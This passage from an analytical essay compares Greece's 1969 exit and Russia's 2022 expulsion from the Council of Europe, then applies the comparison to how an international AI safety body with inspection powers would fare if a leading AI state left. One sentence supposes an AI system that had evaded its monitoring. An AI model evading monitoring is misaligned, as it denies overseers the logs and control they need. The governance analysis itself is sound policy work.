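Most of this came from the investigation, however, and the Commission would have produced the same report if Greece had stayed. The political process showed that eleven governments would act against an ally because of such findings, which made it harder to dismiss the Convention as a statement of good intentions. The legal scholar Georgia Bechlivanou still saw "a total lack of effectiveness", because the junta did not restore the rights it had taken away. Both assessments can be right, since an institution can gain prestige from a case without helping its victims.

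The governments soon stopped treating the Greek case as a precedent for threatening a military regime's membership, although some were still willing to take such a regime to Strasbourg. When the Turkish army seized power in 1980, the Committee took no action under Article 8. Five governments brought a case against Turkey before the Commission in 1982 and settled it three years later.

### Enforcement after 26 years

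An obvious objection to the integrity argument is that the Council of Europe tolerated Russia's violations for 26 years. In *The Council of Europe's Sharp Turn* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Esra Demir-Gürsel points out that the organisation's behaviour changed suddenly in 2022, while Russia's pattern of breaking international law did not. She cites another lawyer, Andrew Forde, who thought the decision had set a very high threshold for a serious violation of Article 3. If only invading another member is serious enough, a government can jail its opponents and ignore judgments with little risk to its membership.

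The delay is a good reason to criticise the earlier decisions, but it did not justify keeping Russia in the organisation in March 2022. The ministers were already late in applying the membership conditions, and letting Russia stay would have meant not applying them at all. Still, one expulsion in more than 70 years hardly proves that the organisation routinely enforces its conditions.

Other serious violators have stayed. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found a similar pattern when they studied why international organisations suspend some members for retreating from democracy and spare others. According to the summary they published with *Replication Data for: Credible Commitments?*, the other members tend to shield geopolitically important states, particularly those with large oil resources. Russia fitted that description for most of its membership. Turkey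 has little oil, but it is a large NATO member, and Demir-Gürsel notes that European governments rely on it to limit the arrival of refugees.

Unequal enforcement weakens the organisation's claim to integrity, but it does not make Russia's expulsion wrong. The consistent response would be to act against the other violators, since readmitting Russia would only add another violator.

### The charge of imperialism

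Some critical legal scholars object more radically that the expulsion was an act of European imperialism. They argue that the Council of Europe expanded after the Cold War by making new members copy its western European founders, and that it expelled Russia once Russia refused and began to compete with the West for control of eastern Europe.

The critics base much of their argument on how the organisation treated other wars. Turkey kept its membership after invading Cyprus in 1974. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, many members of the Council of Europe took part, and the Assembly only regretted that military action "had to be taken". In 2003 it called the invasion of Iraq unjustified but did not ask Britain to withdraw its troops. The Committee condemned a breach of peace "on the European continent" only in 2022, and the phrase appears in none of its statements on Cyprus, Georgia or the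 fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan. The critics infer that the organisation treats an attack as serious only when it happens close to western Europe.

These comparisons are fair evidence of double standards, but geography does not explain them well. Crimea is part of the same country as Kyiv, and the ministers did not use Article 8 when Russia annexed it in 2014. The difference in 2022 was the scale of the attack. The Committee's full phrase, a breach of peace "of unprecedented magnitude", refers to size as well as place.

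The theory also does not easily explain who wanted Russia out. Ukraine, Georgia and the Baltic states, which Moscow had once ruled, protested against Russia's return to the Assembly in 2019. France and Germany, which should be at the centre of any western European empire, had worked to arrange it. In March 2022, the Assembly voted 216 to none, with three abstentions, in favour of ending Russia's membership.

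The critics are right that new members had little say over the standards they had to meet. But Russia applied to join, and thousands of Russians a year used those standards against their own government. Anyone who calls the standards a foreign imposition is taking the government's side against those Russians.

### Decisions without Russia

Since the expulsion, member governments have used the Council of Europe to pursue Russia, and their ministers have pledged to use the organisation's full capacity to hold the country accountable.

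In May 2023 the Committee set up the Register of Damage with the support of about 40 states and the European Union. In June 2025 the organisation signed an agreement with Ukraine to create a special tribunal for the crime of aggression, which means planning or launching an unlawful war. A treaty for a commission to decide the claims in the register followed that December.

Russia could not have vetoed the register even as a full member, so the expulsion cannot be credited with all of this. The register is a partial agreement, which only willing states join, and the Committee can authorise one by a two-thirds majority. If Russia had only been suspended, it would have had no vote. The expulsion did remove Russia's veto over changes to the Convention that every party must ratify. Russia had used that veto to delay the Court's single-judge procedure.

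The larger gain was probably that Russia could no longer threaten to leave, as it had in 2019. If it had remained a suspended member, some governments would probably have argued that a tribunal for its leaders would drive Russia out for good.

### Replacing the Russian contribution

Russia had also used its contribution as a threat. It paid €33,948,208 in 2021, as Véronique Leblanc reported for Agence Europe, and its share for 2022 was about 7% of the €477 million budget. The Council of Europe sets each member's contribution based on population and wealth, so it could not replace Russia with another member that would pay as much.

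The remaining members began looking for the money almost immediately. The German parliament voted for an initiative to protect the organisation from financial damage after the suspension. In a statement published by the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), its president, Tiny Kox, then urged the parliaments of the other 45 members to press their governments for more funding.

There was some doubt about whether every government would agree to pay more. The British foreign secretary, Liz Truss, agreed only on the Thursday before the foreign ministers ended their meeting in Turin in May 2022. Agence Europe reported that all 46 members would pay more.

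According to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for substantial increase*, the members covered a gap of more than €27 million in 2022 and more than €35 million in 2023. The 2022 figure is smaller because Russia still owed its contribution for the days before its expulsion. The 2023 cost was about five cents for each of the nearly 700 million people in the remaining states. Ingjerd Schou, the Norwegian member who reported on the budget, still thought the organisation needed more money, because its leaders had just given it new tasks at a summit in Reykjavik.

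In 2019, a budget gap of similar size had helped push the governments into concessions. In 2022 they filled the gap within about two months, so they could probably have afforded to resist in 2019. *What Financial Resources Does the Council of Europe Have or Need?* argues that financing affects both the influence of individual members and the organisation's independence. Russia's contribution gave it leverage only as long as the other members preferred changing the rules to covering the shortfall.

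### The queue at the Court

The fall in the Court's backlog seems at first to be another benefit. At the end of 2021, the Court had 70,150 applications pending, about 17,000 of them against Russia. By the end of 2025, the total had fallen to 53,450, the lowest for 20 years, according to the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report* (2026). The Court received 31,800 applications that year and decided 38,573.

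The backlog then started growing again. The European Court of Human Rights' *Statistics 1/1-31/10/2026* (2026) puts it at 59,800 at the end of October 2026, even though the Court had dropped 879 Russian applications that summer.

| | January to October 2025 | January to October 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New applications assigned to judges | 27,500 | 33,550 | +22% |
| Applications decided | 26,489 | 26,894 | +2% |

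The growth was in the simpler cases that go to committees of three judges. These rose from 38,300 to 46,600, while the number waiting for a Chamber or the Grand Chamber fell from 9,300 to 7,300.

About 5,700 of the pending applications concern Russia's armed conflicts. Excluding them, the Court has roughly 54,000 cases. At the end of 2021, it had about 53,000 that did not involve Russia. People in the other member states are therefore in a queue about as long as before the expulsion. It would probably be longer if Russians were still sending in 9,000 new applications a year. But the Court avoids that work only because the victims can no longer apply, so the reduction has nothing to do with integrity.

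### Research on other organisations

Using mainly news reports, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found 488 exits from international organisations since 1914, across 534 organisations. About four-fifths were withdrawals and the rest were forced suspensions. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that withdrawals have not become more common, and that about half of the states that withdraw later return. The states that leave usually want different policies from the other members, so those that remain may find it easier to agree.

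An organisation might still fear that losing a member will destroy it. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) tests this on 532 organisations between 1909 and 2014, of which 136 died. It counts an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its secretariat.

For each year, they recorded whether any member had announced its withdrawal, then estimated how this affected the organisation's risk of dying in the next year. Their statistical model, a Cox proportional hazards model, allowed for differences in the organisations' size, region and purpose, and for the two world wars. In the table, a positive estimate means a higher risk. An estimate is less certain when its standard error is large relative to the estimate itself.

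| Withdrawal | Estimate | Standard error | Effect on the risk of death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By any member | 0.455 | 0.711 | No clear effect |
| Number of members leaving | 0.264 | 0.341 | No clear effect |
| By a founding member | 1.664 | 0.669 | About five times higher |
| By an economically powerful member | −36.989 | 0.288 | Lower |

The last estimate is too extreme to take literally, since it would mean that the risk almost vanished. Such models tend to produce numbers like this when the event never occurs in one group, so probably no organisation died in the year after a powerful member announced its exit. The simple count is more informative. Powerful members left 51 organisations, and five of those eventually died.

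The case histories suggest why most survived. The United States provided a quarter of the budget of the UN Industrial Development Organization when it left in the mid-1990s. The organisation cut its staff and restructured, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, while Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. By contrast, the International Bauxite Association, whose members produced the ore used to make aluminium, lost Australia, which mined about 30% of the world's bauxite. It then dissolved because it could no longer influence the market.

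Neither Greece nor Russia was a founding member of the Council of Europe, though Greece joined only three months after the founders. Russia would count as economically powerful. The organisation's survival after both departures is therefore consistent with the study's results, although the study's data end before 2022 and cover withdrawals, not expulsions.

Survival is also a much lower standard than integrity, since an organisation can keep its secretariat and hold meetings while its members ignore its rules. In an interview for Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas said they wished they could have examined how exits affect an organisation's legitimacy, but left this to future research.

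Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) find in *Exit from International Organizations* that leaving harms the state that goes. After an exit, firms that assess political risk are more likely to downgrade the country, other countries sign fewer treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. If governments know about these consequences, seeing another state removed could make them more careful to follow the rules.

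### The behaviour of other members

Demir-Gürsel considered this possibility nine days after the expulsion, with Turkey as her main example. Turkey was holding Osman Kavala, a businessman and philanthropist, in defiance of a judgment by the Court. The Committee had begun infringement proceedings in February 2022, before Russia invaded Ukraine. Demir-Gürsel thought Turkey might now take the threat of expulsion seriously and release him. But she also thought the Council of Europe might avoid confronting its other members so that they stayed united against Russia.

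A Turkish court sentenced Kavala to life in prison a month after she wrote, and in July 2022 the Court ruled that Turkey had breached its duty to comply with the judgment. The Committee could then have considered suspension but did not use Article 8, and Kavala was still in prison in 2025.

Governments with better records have not become noticeably more deferential to the Court either. In May 2025 nine of them, led by Italy and Denmark, published a letter complaining that the Court had interpreted the Convention too broadly in migration cases. The Court's president, Mattias Guyomar, has since pointed out that only about 1.5% of pending applications concern migration. The letter is hard to reconcile with the idea that expelling Russia increased respect for the Court's authority, although a government can criticise the Court and still obey it.

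The Parliamentary Assembly became stricter. In January 2024 it refused to accept Azerbaijan's delegation, citing, among other things, political prisoners and the treatment of Armenians in Nagorno-Karabakh. A year later it accepted Georgia's delegation only on conditions, after a disputed election and a violent crackdown on protesters. These decisions are some evidence that the organisation now applies its standards more readily, at least to smaller states. But neither government gave way, and both delegations stopped taking part, as Russia's had after 2014.

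## Keeping up pressure from outside and readmitting a former member

The Council of Europe has even less influence over a government that has left, because that government no longer has a membership to lose. The Greek junta stayed in power for more than four and a half years after Pipinelis walked out, and President Putin was still in office in late 2026. Greece rejoined about four months after the junta fell. No other former member has rejoined, so Greece is the only precedent for Russia's return.

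### What brought down the Greek junta

According to *Lessons Learned*, Greece's exit from the Council of Europe contributed to the junta's isolation and eventually to its fall. This is hard to test because other outside influences were also acting on the junta at the time, and most predated the exit.

| Outside influence | Began | After December 1969 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Community freeze on aid | 1967 | Continued until the junta fell |
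| American ban on supplying heavy weapons | 1967 | Ended in September 1970 |
| NATO membership | 1952 | Continued |
| Investigation by the Commission | 1967 | Stalled once the junta stopped co-operating |

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had signed an agreement with Greece in 1961 meant to prepare it for membership. After the coup, the Community withheld the rest of a loan package and stopped work on closer ties, though it continued to cut tariffs. The freeze probably hurt the junta more than losing its seat in the Council of Europe did, but it began more than two years before Greece left the Council and would presumably have continued if Greece had stayed.

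American support for Greece's military government grew after the country left the Council of Europe. The United States, its main supplier of weapons, resumed full arms deliveries about nine months later. Vice President Spiro Agnew visited Athens in 1971, and American destroyers began using the Athens area as a home port the following year. NATO's treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, and Greece remained in the alliance throughout.

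The regime fell after crises at home and in Cyprus. In November 1973 the army crushed a student occupation of the Athens Polytechnic, killing at least 24 people. A week later a hardliner, Brigadier Dimitrios Ioannidis, overthrew Papadopoulos and abandoned his plan for elections. On 15 July 1974 Ioannidis's regime backed a coup against the president of Cyprus, Archbishop Makarios. Turkey invaded the island five days later, and the Greek army's attempt to mobilise for war was chaotic. On 23 July the officers handed power to civilians.

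The officers gave up power because they had provoked a war they could not fight, and they would have faced the same war if Greece had still been a member of the Council of Europe. Isolation may still have left them with fewer friends in the junta's final week.

### What Pipinelis's regret can show

The best evidence that leaving the Council hurt the junta is that its foreign minister, Pipinelis, told the American Secretary of State he regretted it. A foreign minister has little reason to admit his government's mistake to an important ally. His regret was also consistent with his earlier prediction that leaving would increase the pressure on Greece.

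However, the exit was a personal defeat for Pipinelis. He was a monarchist who wanted King Constantine to return from exile and elections to follow in 1971, and he had used the case in Strasbourg as leverage against the junta's hardliners. His regret may reflect his defeat by them more than the government's losses abroad. It does not show that Papadopoulos felt the same way or that anyone changed policy as a result. Pipinelis died in July 1970, too early to judge the longer-term effects.

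His position also suggests how the exit could have delayed change, by depriving the less extreme members of the government of an argument for reform. But that argument had not worked while Greece was a member. Even with eleven governments ready to suspend Greece, Pipinelis could not offer them a date for elections. The exit probably made little difference to how long the junta lasted. Its clearest effect was on the prisoners in the second Greek case, because nobody in Strasbourg could investigate their torture claims any more.

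### How Greece came back

Konstantinos Karamanlis, a conservative former prime minister, returned from Paris on 24 July 1974 to lead a civilian government. Within weeks it freed political prisoners and restored most of the 1952 constitution, and in September it legalised the Communist Party.

The Council of Europe began preparing for Greece's return before the country had voted. CVCE's list of documents shows how quickly it moved:

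1. On 14 October the Council's secretariat set out the steps for admission and examined which of the treaties that Greece had joined before 1970 would still apply to it.
2. On 22 October the Committee of Ministers, noting that the government had decided to hold free elections, asked the Secretary General for a report and a draft invitation.
3. On 17 November Greeks elected a parliament, and Karamanlis's party won a large majority.
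4. On 28 November, after a favourable opinion from the Assembly, the Committee invited Greece to rejoin. Greece became a member the same day.

Greece rejoined the Council 128 days after the junta fell and only 11 days after the election. In its 1969 report, the Commission had made ten proposals for ending the violations. Eight concerned prison conditions, control of the police and the independence of judges, and the last two called for a free press and free elections. Greece had clearly met the last two by November 1974, but the timetable left little time to check the other eight. Greek courts did not try the junta's leaders, or the military policemen who had tortured prisoners, until 1975. The president was still General Phaedon Gizikis, whom Ioannidis had installed and who stayed in office until December.

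The other governments had good reasons to readmit Greece quickly. Its government was new, and the army that had run the country for seven years was still powerful. In August, Karamanlis had pulled Greek forces out of NATO's military command in protest at the alliance's failure to stop the Turkish invasion. Council membership was a quick way to tie Greece to democratic western Europe, and the country applied to join the European Community the following June.

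Greece ratified the Convention again on the day it rejoined, along with the First Protocol, because it had denounced the Convention in 1969. It accepted the Court's jurisdiction only in 1979 and individual applications only in 1985. For eleven years after rejoining, a Greek mistreated by the police therefore still depended on another government to bring a case, as in 1967.

The ministers could hardly have demanded more in 1974, because states could still choose whether to accept individual applications and the Court's jurisdiction. France had ratified the Convention only that May and did not let individuals apply until 1981. The 1998 reform made both compulsory, so if Russia returned, its people could apply directly to the Court as soon as it ratified the Convention.

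### Contact with Russian exiles

When the Assembly recommended ending Russia's membership, it wanted to keep contact with Russian society, so in the same opinion it proposed that the Council of Europe continue to support human-rights defenders, independent media and "democratic forces" in Russia. *Russian democratic forces* (Kross, 2025) describes the contacts that followed. The Assembly's leaders met exiled opposition figures in Paris in March 2023 and announced an informal platform for dialogue that October. After Navalny's death in 2024, the Assembly appointed Eerik-Niiles Kross, an Estonian member, to co-ordinate its dealings with these opposition figures.

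Kross proposed replacing these occasional meetings with a permanent body, the Platform for Dialogue with Russian Democratic Forces. The Assembly agreed in October 2025 by 80 votes to none, with four abstentions, according to the opposition politician Vladimir Kara-Murza in The Moscow Times' *Europe’s Top Rights Body to Create ‘Platform for Dialogue’* (2025). Most of the Assembly's roughly 300 members did not vote. Oleksii Honcharenko, a member of Ukraine's delegation, said in Ukrinform's *PACE’s ‘Russian democrats’ platform draws strong reservations from Ukraine* that the delegation withheld its support because of strong reservations about the format and the likely participants. He said the Ukrainians had at least obtained some amendments, including a 30% quota of places. In its call for candidates, PACE reserved a third of the places for Russia's indigenous peoples and national minorities.

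Under Kross's plan, the Russian participants can attend committee meetings during the Assembly's sessions and speak if the chair allows it, but they cannot vote. The Assembly's Bureau, its steering body, approves the list of participants for one session at a time and was due to review the arrangement after a year.

The entry conditions are strict. Kross's draft required participants to live in exile, recognise Ukraine's borders including Crimea, and support the prosecution of Russian war crimes. Participants must also have signed the Berlin Declaration of April 2023, in which opposition figures called Putin's government "illegitimate and criminal". Meduza (2026) counted 15 criteria in the final version, one of which excludes anyone who has held a government post since 2014. Senior Assembly officials choose the participants, so Russian voters have no say in the selection.

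Fifteen Russians took part in the first meeting, in Strasbourg in January 2026. They included Mikhail Khodorkovsky, Kara-Murza, the former member of parliament Dmitry Gudkov and Natalia Arno, who heads the Free Russia Foundation, according to the Council of Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly holds exchanges with Russian democratic forces*. Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation, which had built a network of activists across Russia, was not eligible because it had not signed the Berlin Declaration. Kross reports that attempts to involve it in the Assembly's earlier initiatives had failed.

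The absence of Navalny's organisation is one reason to doubt that the platform represents the Russian opposition. The Belarusian exiles who already had a delegation at the Assembly had a recognised leader and a common structure, whereas the Russian groups co-operate only selectively. Critics quoted in *Russia’s Opposition Has Representation in PACE. Can They Achieve Anything?* (Garvey, 2026) questioned what the platform could accomplish. After the winter and spring sessions, Iromashvili (2026) doubted whether the democratic "other Russia" existed in the form European institutions had assumed.

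The Russian government banned the platform in October 2026 by adding it to its list of "undesirable" organisations, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Designates Opposition Delegation at PACE as ‘Undesirable’* (2026) reported. People affiliated with such an organisation face up to four years in prison, and those who organise its work face up to six. Several participants were already facing criminal charges in Russia. Because they live abroad, the ban matters less to them than to people inside the country who might have worked with them.

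The platform was still operating in December 2026, when its members met the Bureau in Vienna. Petra Bayr, the Assembly's president, said in a PACE statement that the Assembly and the exiles would be ready "when the window of opportunity comes".

The platform lets the exiles brief European parliamentarians and lobby for practical help. Kross suggests, for example, that governments replace expired Russian passports for people who cannot safely visit a Russian consulate. The platform is less suited to preparing a change of government. In Greece, a general appointed by the junta swore in Karamanlis, and officials of the old regime helped hand over power. If something similar happened in Russia, the Assembly would need to deal with people whom the platform's rules exclude.

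### Proposed conditions for Russia's return

No Council of Europe body has published a list of conditions for readmitting Russia. In law, Russia would face the same "able and willing" test as in 1996. According to PACE, Bayr said at the platform's first meeting that a different Russia could return "not by rhetoric, but by transformation". She mentioned institutional reform, political responsibility and a profound change in public attitudes. Such a change in attitudes would be very hard to measure.

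The platform's entry conditions suggest that the Assembly would expect any Russian government to recognise the borders of Ukraine, Georgia and Moldova and co-operate with war-crimes investigations. Kross also wanted Russians to address their country's colonial legacy and the rights of its national minorities.

Brummer considers Russia's return extremely unlikely while Putin is president. In his view, a new president would not be enough unless the new leadership also changed its policy towards Europe. If that happened, Brummer would make Russia carry out the reforms before admission, unlike in 1996, while the Council could still use membership as an incentive.

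He would also require Russia to settle its border with Ukraine before readmission. The Council of Europe admitted Armenia and Azerbaijan in 2001 with their conflict unresolved, and they fought another war nearly 20 years later. By the same reasoning, Russia should first withdraw its troops from Moldova, which it promised to do in 1996, and from Georgia.

Greece's return can be reconciled with Brummer's argument, even though Greece had not yet adopted a new constitution or put a single torturer on trial. It had already held free elections and restored the basic freedoms that the junta had abolished, and its new leaders had governed a democracy before. The Council of Europe was relying on what Greece had done since July rather than on promises like those it accepted from Russia in 1996.

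A reforming Russian government might need years to meet strict conditions for readmission. Only members can join the Convention, so Russians would remain without access to the Court while officials from the old regime still ran many police stations and prisons. The Assembly could restore some political contact in the meantime by giving a new Russian parliament special guest status, which it granted to Russia in 1992, four years before admission. This would let Russian members attend and speak without a vote, but it would not help someone with a complaint against the police.

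Brummer also proposes measures that would apply if Russia rejoined. He thinks the Council of Europe monitored Russia well enough the first time, but he suggests adding milder penalties to Article 8, such as fines or exclusion from joint programmes with the European Union. All the members would have to agree, and he expects countries such as Turkey to resist because they could be the next targets. Fines would probably have had little effect on Russia, which withheld its whole contribution for two years. Brummer warns that new penalties would achieve nothing unless governments were willing to use them.

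His proposals for a return do not cover the debts and cases Russia left behind. Russia would still owe about €3.4 billion under the Court's judgments, and the Court could restore the applications it struck out in 2026. The other governments would have to decide whether Russia must pay before it rejoins or can pay afterwards on an agreed schedule.

### Why Russia's return would be harder

By the end of 2026, Russia had been outside the Council of Europe for longer than Greece had been. The most important difference between the two cases is that the Greek government fell. The Assembly refused to recognise Greek delegates until they came from a freely elected parliament, and it would probably apply the same test to Russia. In the autumn of 2026, the Assembly adopted a resolution called *Fake 'elections' in Russia and its destabilising attacks on Europe*.

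A change of government would also solve less in Russia than it did in Greece. The Greek junta had violated the rights of people in Greece, and its successors could end most of those violations by repealing decrees and releasing prisoners. Russia, however, attacked another member, so a new president who stopped the war would still have to compensate Ukraine and give up territory that the Russian constitution describes as part of Russia. Ukraine has only one vote in the Committee of Ministers, but the other members seem unlikely to invite Russia back against Ukraine's wishes.

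Greece's allies had wanted to keep it in the Council of Europe even under the junta, and welcomed it back as soon as they could. Russia has few allies there. Brummer records that when the Committee suspended Russia in 2022, only Armenia joined Russia in voting against. Turkey abstained, Azerbaijan did not vote and Serbia was absent. Russia's most important partners, such as China and India, are not members, and their trade with Russia does not depend on its human rights record.

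Finally, Greece was a country of 9 million people that needed western European markets and hoped to join the European Community. Russia has 16 times as many people, nuclear weapons, and no comparable offer of membership. The Council of Europe has little to offer Russia's present government in exchange for reform. A future government might want membership for the same reasons Yeltsin's did, to show that the country had changed and to protect itself against opponents at home.

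## Applying the comparison to the loss of a major AI developer

An international body with AI safety rules would be in a harder position than the Council of Europe if it lost a state that hosts leading developers. In late 2026, the main such states are the United States and China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models will stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

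No international body can yet order inspections of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems in both countries. Several researchers have proposed such a body and drafted terms for leaving it, mostly with arms-control and environmental treaties in mind. They do not make the comparison with Greece and Russia, which is only an analogy. The one direct link between the two subjects is a treaty on AI that the Council of Europe drew up.

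### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (the AI convention) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Russia took part in the preparatory work. All 47 member states at the time belonged to CAHAI, the committee that worked out what such a treaty might contain, according to the Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2021).

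The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) records that in mid-2021 Konstantin Kosorukov, an official in the Russian foreign ministry's legal department, was one of two co-ordinators of the sub-group on compliance, co-operation and follow-up. Russia was then defying the Court's order to release Alexei Navalny. That October, a working group with four listed Russian delegates unanimously approved draft chapters on assessing the impact of AI systems and on their use by public authorities. After the meeting, Russia told the secretariat that it could support neither chapter, according to the *Abridged Report* (2021).

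A new committee began negotiating the treaty in Rome on 4 April 2022, 19 days after the expulsion. It built on CAHAI's work, according to ECNL's *New Committee on Artificial Intelligence launches negotiations in the Council of Europe* (2022), but the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2022) includes no Russian delegation. Russia therefore helped prepare for the AI convention but was absent when the negotiations opened.

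Council of Europe members, the European Union and 11 other states that helped draft the treaty can sign it. The 11 include the United States, Canada and Japan, but not Russia or China. Any other state needs an invitation. According to a Council of Europe note (2025), the state's foreign minister normally writes to the Secretary General, whose staff consult every member and every party to the treaty. All the parties must agree, and so must two-thirds of the Committee of Ministers. The invitation lapses after five years, and a non-member that joins has to help pay for the treaty's monitoring. Ukraine signed in May 2025, so once it ratifies, it will be able to block an invitation to Russia on its own.

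Nobody can use this procedure until the treaty is in force, which requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) lists 21 signatories, including the United States, but only one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026.

The treaty also covers another expulsion like Russia's in 2022. Under Article 23 of the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), the parties may restrict an expelled state's role in their meetings. The state remains a party, with all its duties, until it denounces the treaty. This is close to what Mantilla Blanco wanted for the European Convention on Human Rights. However, the main clause covers only expulsion under Article 8 of the Statute. If a state withdrew first, as Greece did, the parties would have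 to rely on a vaguer sentence about non-members with which the Committee of Ministers has ended its relations.

The AI convention would do little to control frontier AI even if every signatory ratified it. It excludes national defence, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet available for use. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) confirms that the parties' conference can only make non-binding recommendations. The treaty also provides for no inspections, so none would be lost if the United States abandoned it.

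### What a stronger body would lose

Suppose governments created a body that could require developers in member states to report serious incidents, admit inspectors to their data centres and let it test new models before release. Its work would correspond roughly to that of the Court.

| Council of Europe | AI body | After the state leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Court's jurisdiction | Inspection, incident reporting and access for testing | Ends for new events on the cut-off date |
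| Pending applications | Open investigations | Can continue, but new evidence becomes scarce |
| Unpaid awards | Findings that a developer has not acted on | Remain on record, but other states must enforce them |

The first row is the closest match. In both cases outsiders lose the right to examine what happens after a certain day. The AI body could still test products sold abroad and any model that its developer had published for download. It would lose information about models that a company used only internally and about training runs still under way, where early warning matters most.

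Open investigations would probably fare worse than the applications against Russia did. The Court could decide many of those applications without Russia's help, largely because applicants could submit the rulings against them. But an investigator asking why an AI system had evaded its monitoring would need logs that the developer holds. That investigation would be more like the second Greek case, which stalled when the junta stopped answering.

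Unenforced findings differ from unpaid awards in two ways. A finding that a model is unsafe loses value once the developer replaces the model, while an unpaid award gains interest. But other governments could act on the finding without the departed state's help, for example by banning the model from their own markets, whereas Russia's victims have to hope for seizures of state property, which sovereign immunity protects.

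### A hypothetical departure

The figures in this example are invented. Members of an AI body hold 90% of the world's computing power used for frontier training. One member, which holds 30% of the world total, then leaves. The table shows how much of that total the body's inspectors can check, depending on how that state behaved before it left. In the middle column, it had opened only a third of its computing power to inspection. The other members comply throughout.

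| | Had complied | Had partly obstructed | Had fully obstructed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covered by the rules before | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Open to inspectors before | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Open to inspectors after | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Inspection lost | 30 points | 10 points | None |

If the state had complied, its exit badly hurts the body, because the share of computing power that nobody inspects rises from 10% to 40%. The body would have no reason to expel such a state for breaking AI rules, so the state would normally leave by withdrawing or by being expelled over something unrelated to AI.

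If the state had fully obstructed inspections, 40% was already going unchecked, and its exit makes the official figures accurate. The body still loses the chance that the state would have changed its mind. If keeping the state inside had a one-in-five chance of winning full access, the expected loss is a fifth of 30 points, or six points. Governments would argue about that probability much as they argued about Russia, which made some reforms in 26 years but never fully complied.

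The partial case is the hardest, and probably the most realistic. By expelling the state, the body loses inspection of 10% of the total computing power. Measured by inspection alone, the integrity argument justifies that loss only if tolerating the obstruction would have led the other members, who hold 60% of the total, to close off more than a sixth of their own computing power. There is little evidence that Russia's expulsion improved other governments' behaviour, so the AI body would need a stronger reason than setting an example. It might have one if the state was using its vote to weaken the inspections of everyone else.

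A departure could also set off others. If a rival with 20% of computing power also left to keep up, inspectors could check only 40%. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. Finke points out that better training data and algorithms would continue to improve AI even under a limit on computing power, so a state with 30% of computing power might account for much more or much less than 30% of the risk.

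### Who bears the harm

The comparison is weakest on who suffers when a state leaves. The European Convention on Human Rights mainly protects people under a member state's power. Russia's expulsion in 2022 took that protection from the 140 million people in Russia and from Ukrainians under occupation. Citizens of most states that voted for expulsion lost nothing directly.

Because an unsafe AI system can harm people anywhere, governments that expelled the country hosting it would give up some of their own protection. This should make them slower to expel that country and more willing to offer concessions under threat, as the Council of Europe did in 2019 with far less at stake.

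The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that addresses this problem by extending its rules to non-members. The draft first appeared as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *Article XII* of the version on the If Anyone Builds It website treats development of superintelligence "anywhere on earth" as a threat to every party that may justify pre-emptive action in self-defence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that members need not enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce it.

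Under this scheme a state can leave the treaty without escaping the prohibition. The Council of Europe had nothing similar, since the Court's power over new Russian acts ended on the cut-off date. The scheme's legal basis is doubtful, because the article of the UN Charter that the draft cites refers to self-defence after an armed attack. The clause would also be least useful against the departures that matter most. Other governments might threaten a small state that was building a dangerous system, but they would be unlikely to threaten the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons.

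### Leaving without being pushed

Greece and Russia gave notice of withdrawal when other governments were about to act against them. A leading AI state might leave without such a threat, because it expected to win a race, disliked the rules under a new government, or thought a non-member was catching up. The body would then have no breach to prove, so an expulsion procedure would be of no use. Most exits from international organisations are withdrawals, so withdrawal terms probably deserve more care than expulsion terms.

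Some proposals rely on reputation to discourage withdrawal. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends continuously assessing each country's participation and linking the results to its international standing, to limit "arbitrary withdrawal behaviors". It reports that only six of 40 countries surveyed had signed all five of the main international declarations and initiatives on AI safety. Finke also expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless members gain the technical means to shut down each other's AI infrastructure.

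Research on other organisations offers some evidence that states lose trust after leaving. But Russia put up with five years of condemnation over Crimea before the Assembly gave in. A state that others depend on for advanced AI would be even better able to wait.

The concentration of AI in a few countries makes the problem worse. The other members of the Council of Europe could replace Russia's contribution, and the Court could serve their people just as well without Russia. Whether an AI body could survive a similar loss depends on what it does. The UN Industrial Development Organization survived the American exit, while the International Bauxite Association dissolved after Australia left because it could no longer influence the market. An AI body that tested models and published standards would be more like the UN organization, but one that capped computing power would be more like the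 bauxite association, because members would be restraining themselves while the departed state trained larger models.

### Grounds for expulsion

The Council of Europe expelled Russia for invading Ukraine, and the AI convention would let its parties restrict an expelled state for the same reason, even if that state's conduct on AI was good. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) helps to explain this. Many AI frameworks have adopted the membership rules of older organisations, which select states by region, as the Council of Europe does, or by economic status, as the OECD does. Organisations can loosen these rules for particular texts, as the OECD did for its recommendation on AI, which nine non-members had adhered to by 2024.

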